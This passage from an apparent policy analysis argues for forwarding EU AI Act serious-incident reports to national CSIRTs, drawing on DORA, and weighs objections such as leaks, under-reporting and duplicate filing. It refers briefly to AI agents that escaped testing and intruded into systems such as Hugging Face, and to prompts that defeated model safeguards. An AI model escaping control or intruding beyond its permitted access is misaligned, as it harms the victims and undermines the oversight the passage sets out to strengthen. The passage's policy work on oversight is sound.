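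None of these proposals goes as far as DORA. The most direct way to match it would be to extend the AI Office's existing duty to forward information about incidents with high-risk systems. Legislators could apply that duty to serious incident reports about models, and have the reports sent to the countries where the harm occurred, including their CSIRTs, instead of to the provider's country. They could also require, as DORA does, an assessment with ENISA of which other countries need a warning.

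A new law would take at least a year or two. The Commission could do some of this sooner through internal instructions, for example by naming a duty officer who reads each report on arrival and knows whom to call at ENISA. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 probably allow that.

The AI Office already shares some information about incidents, but slowly. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), on 16 November 2026 it gave the AI Act's advisory forum an overview of technological developments that included incidents. A presentation months after an incident can help the forum's members plan, but it comes too late to help anyone under attack.

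### Leaks

The most serious objection to wider sharing is that a leaked report could help someone cause another incident. If the AI Office sent a root cause analysis to an AI authority and a CSIRT in each of the 27 EU countries, at least 54 more offices could hold the exact prompts that defeated a model's safeguards.

This is a strong argument against forwarding every report in full, as DORA does. It is a much weaker argument against tiered sharing, where each recipient gets only what it needs:

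| Recipient | What it would receive | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| All national AI authorities and CSIRTs | The kind of product affected, the danger and the recommended precautions | Warn businesses and public bodies |
| CSIRTs in affected countries | The above, plus targets, stolen passwords and traces of the agent | Help victims remove the intruder |
| AI authorities investigating a product built on the model | The relevant fault, without working attack instructions | Test the product and order changes |
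| AI Office | The full report | Investigate the provider |

CSIRTs already work this way, marking messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share the information. As another safeguard, the Cyber Resilience Act lets a CSIRT delay sharing a sensitive report for justified security reasons.

Writing the shorter versions quickly would be a burden for a small office, but the provider could do most of the writing. Commitment 9 already requires it to recommend actions to the authorities, and the Commission could ask it to attach a short warning that is safe to forward. An official should check the text, because a company might play down its own role, but editing half a page takes far less time than redacting a long technical report.

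### Under-reporting

If every report also went to dozens of other authorities, a company's lawyers would have more reason to argue that an event fell below the threshold.

How much this matters probably depends on which other authorities receive the reports. A data protection authority could use a report to start its own case, and Christoph notes that the maximum fine under the GDPR is 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for model providers under the AI Act. The principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing doesn't stop an authority from investigating the facts in it. A CSIRT is much less threatening because it generally helps victims and doesn't fine anyone. A forwarding duty that began with the CSIRTs would therefore give companies less reason to withhold information.

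Legislators could also bar recipients from using a forwarded report as evidence against the provider. That would reassure companies, but it goes too far if it protects a company whose carelessness harmed people. A better compromise would let recipients use the report at once to contain the harm, but require them to gather their own evidence to support any penalty.

Sharing reports narrowly has not produced full reporting. By 18 September 2026, OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, even though there was no forwarding duty to discourage it.

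### Duplicate reports

Companies already complain about reporting the same event several times. In 2024 AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, asked whether large banks would have to report incidents to the ECB through the ECB's own system as well as under DORA. In response, EBA's *Duplicate ICT Incident Reporting* (2024) cites DORA's preamble, under which such a bank reports to its national supervisor and the supervisor passes the report to the ECB.

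A forwarding duty can reduce duplicate filing, because the authorities share the report among themselves. It works badly only if legislators add it without removing any existing reporting requirements. An AI provider that had to report separately to the AI Office, a national authority and a CSIRT would have good reason to object.

For some high-risk systems, Article 73 limits a provider's AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights if the provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes this kind of rule as a way to limit overlapping obligations and "reporting fatigue".

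Authorities could still receive several reports about one attack, from the hospital, the software company and the AI company. Each organisation knows something different, so the reports aren't really duplicates. But unless they share a reference number, officials may count one attack as three or fail to connect the reports.

### Recipients who can't do much

Many member states were still setting up their AI authorities in mid-2026, and some would have had trouble deciding who should handle a report about a frontier model. Even a well-staffed national authority has no power over the model itself, so it might do nothing with a technical report beyond acknowledging receipt.

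This objection applies to long reports but not to warnings. A national official can tell hospitals to disconnect a particular piece of appointment software without understanding how an agent escaped. Under DORA, EU authorities first assess which countries an incident concerns, so a supervisor in Riga doesn't have to read about every bank failure in Lisbon. The AI Office and ENISA could do the same. They could have handled the small number of known incidents in 2026 this way, though an office of this size could not manage hundreds a month.

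A forwarding duty could have sped up the investigation of the July intrusion at Hugging Face. If OpenAI informed the Commission several days before its public announcement, the AI Office could have told France's CSIRT, which could have called Hugging Face's Paris office. Hugging Face would then have learned sooner whose agent was involved and which logs to ask for. The call would not have stopped the attack, because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by then.

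Stopping an agent at its source requires reaching the provider, and forwarding reports would not give the AI Office any more power over OpenAI's test machines. The Commission has tried to increase its powers through the interim measures in its implementing regulation, but CCIA Europe regards these as beyond the Commission's authority. Legislators could remove that doubt by putting an emergency power in the AI Act itself. The most useful version would let the AI Office order a provider to isolate or shut down a particular agent before any evaluation, and would explicitly cover tests of unreleased models. A mistaken order could ruin an expensive experiment, so the company should get a hearing within days. Losing an experiment would still do less harm than withdrawing a model from every customer in Europe.
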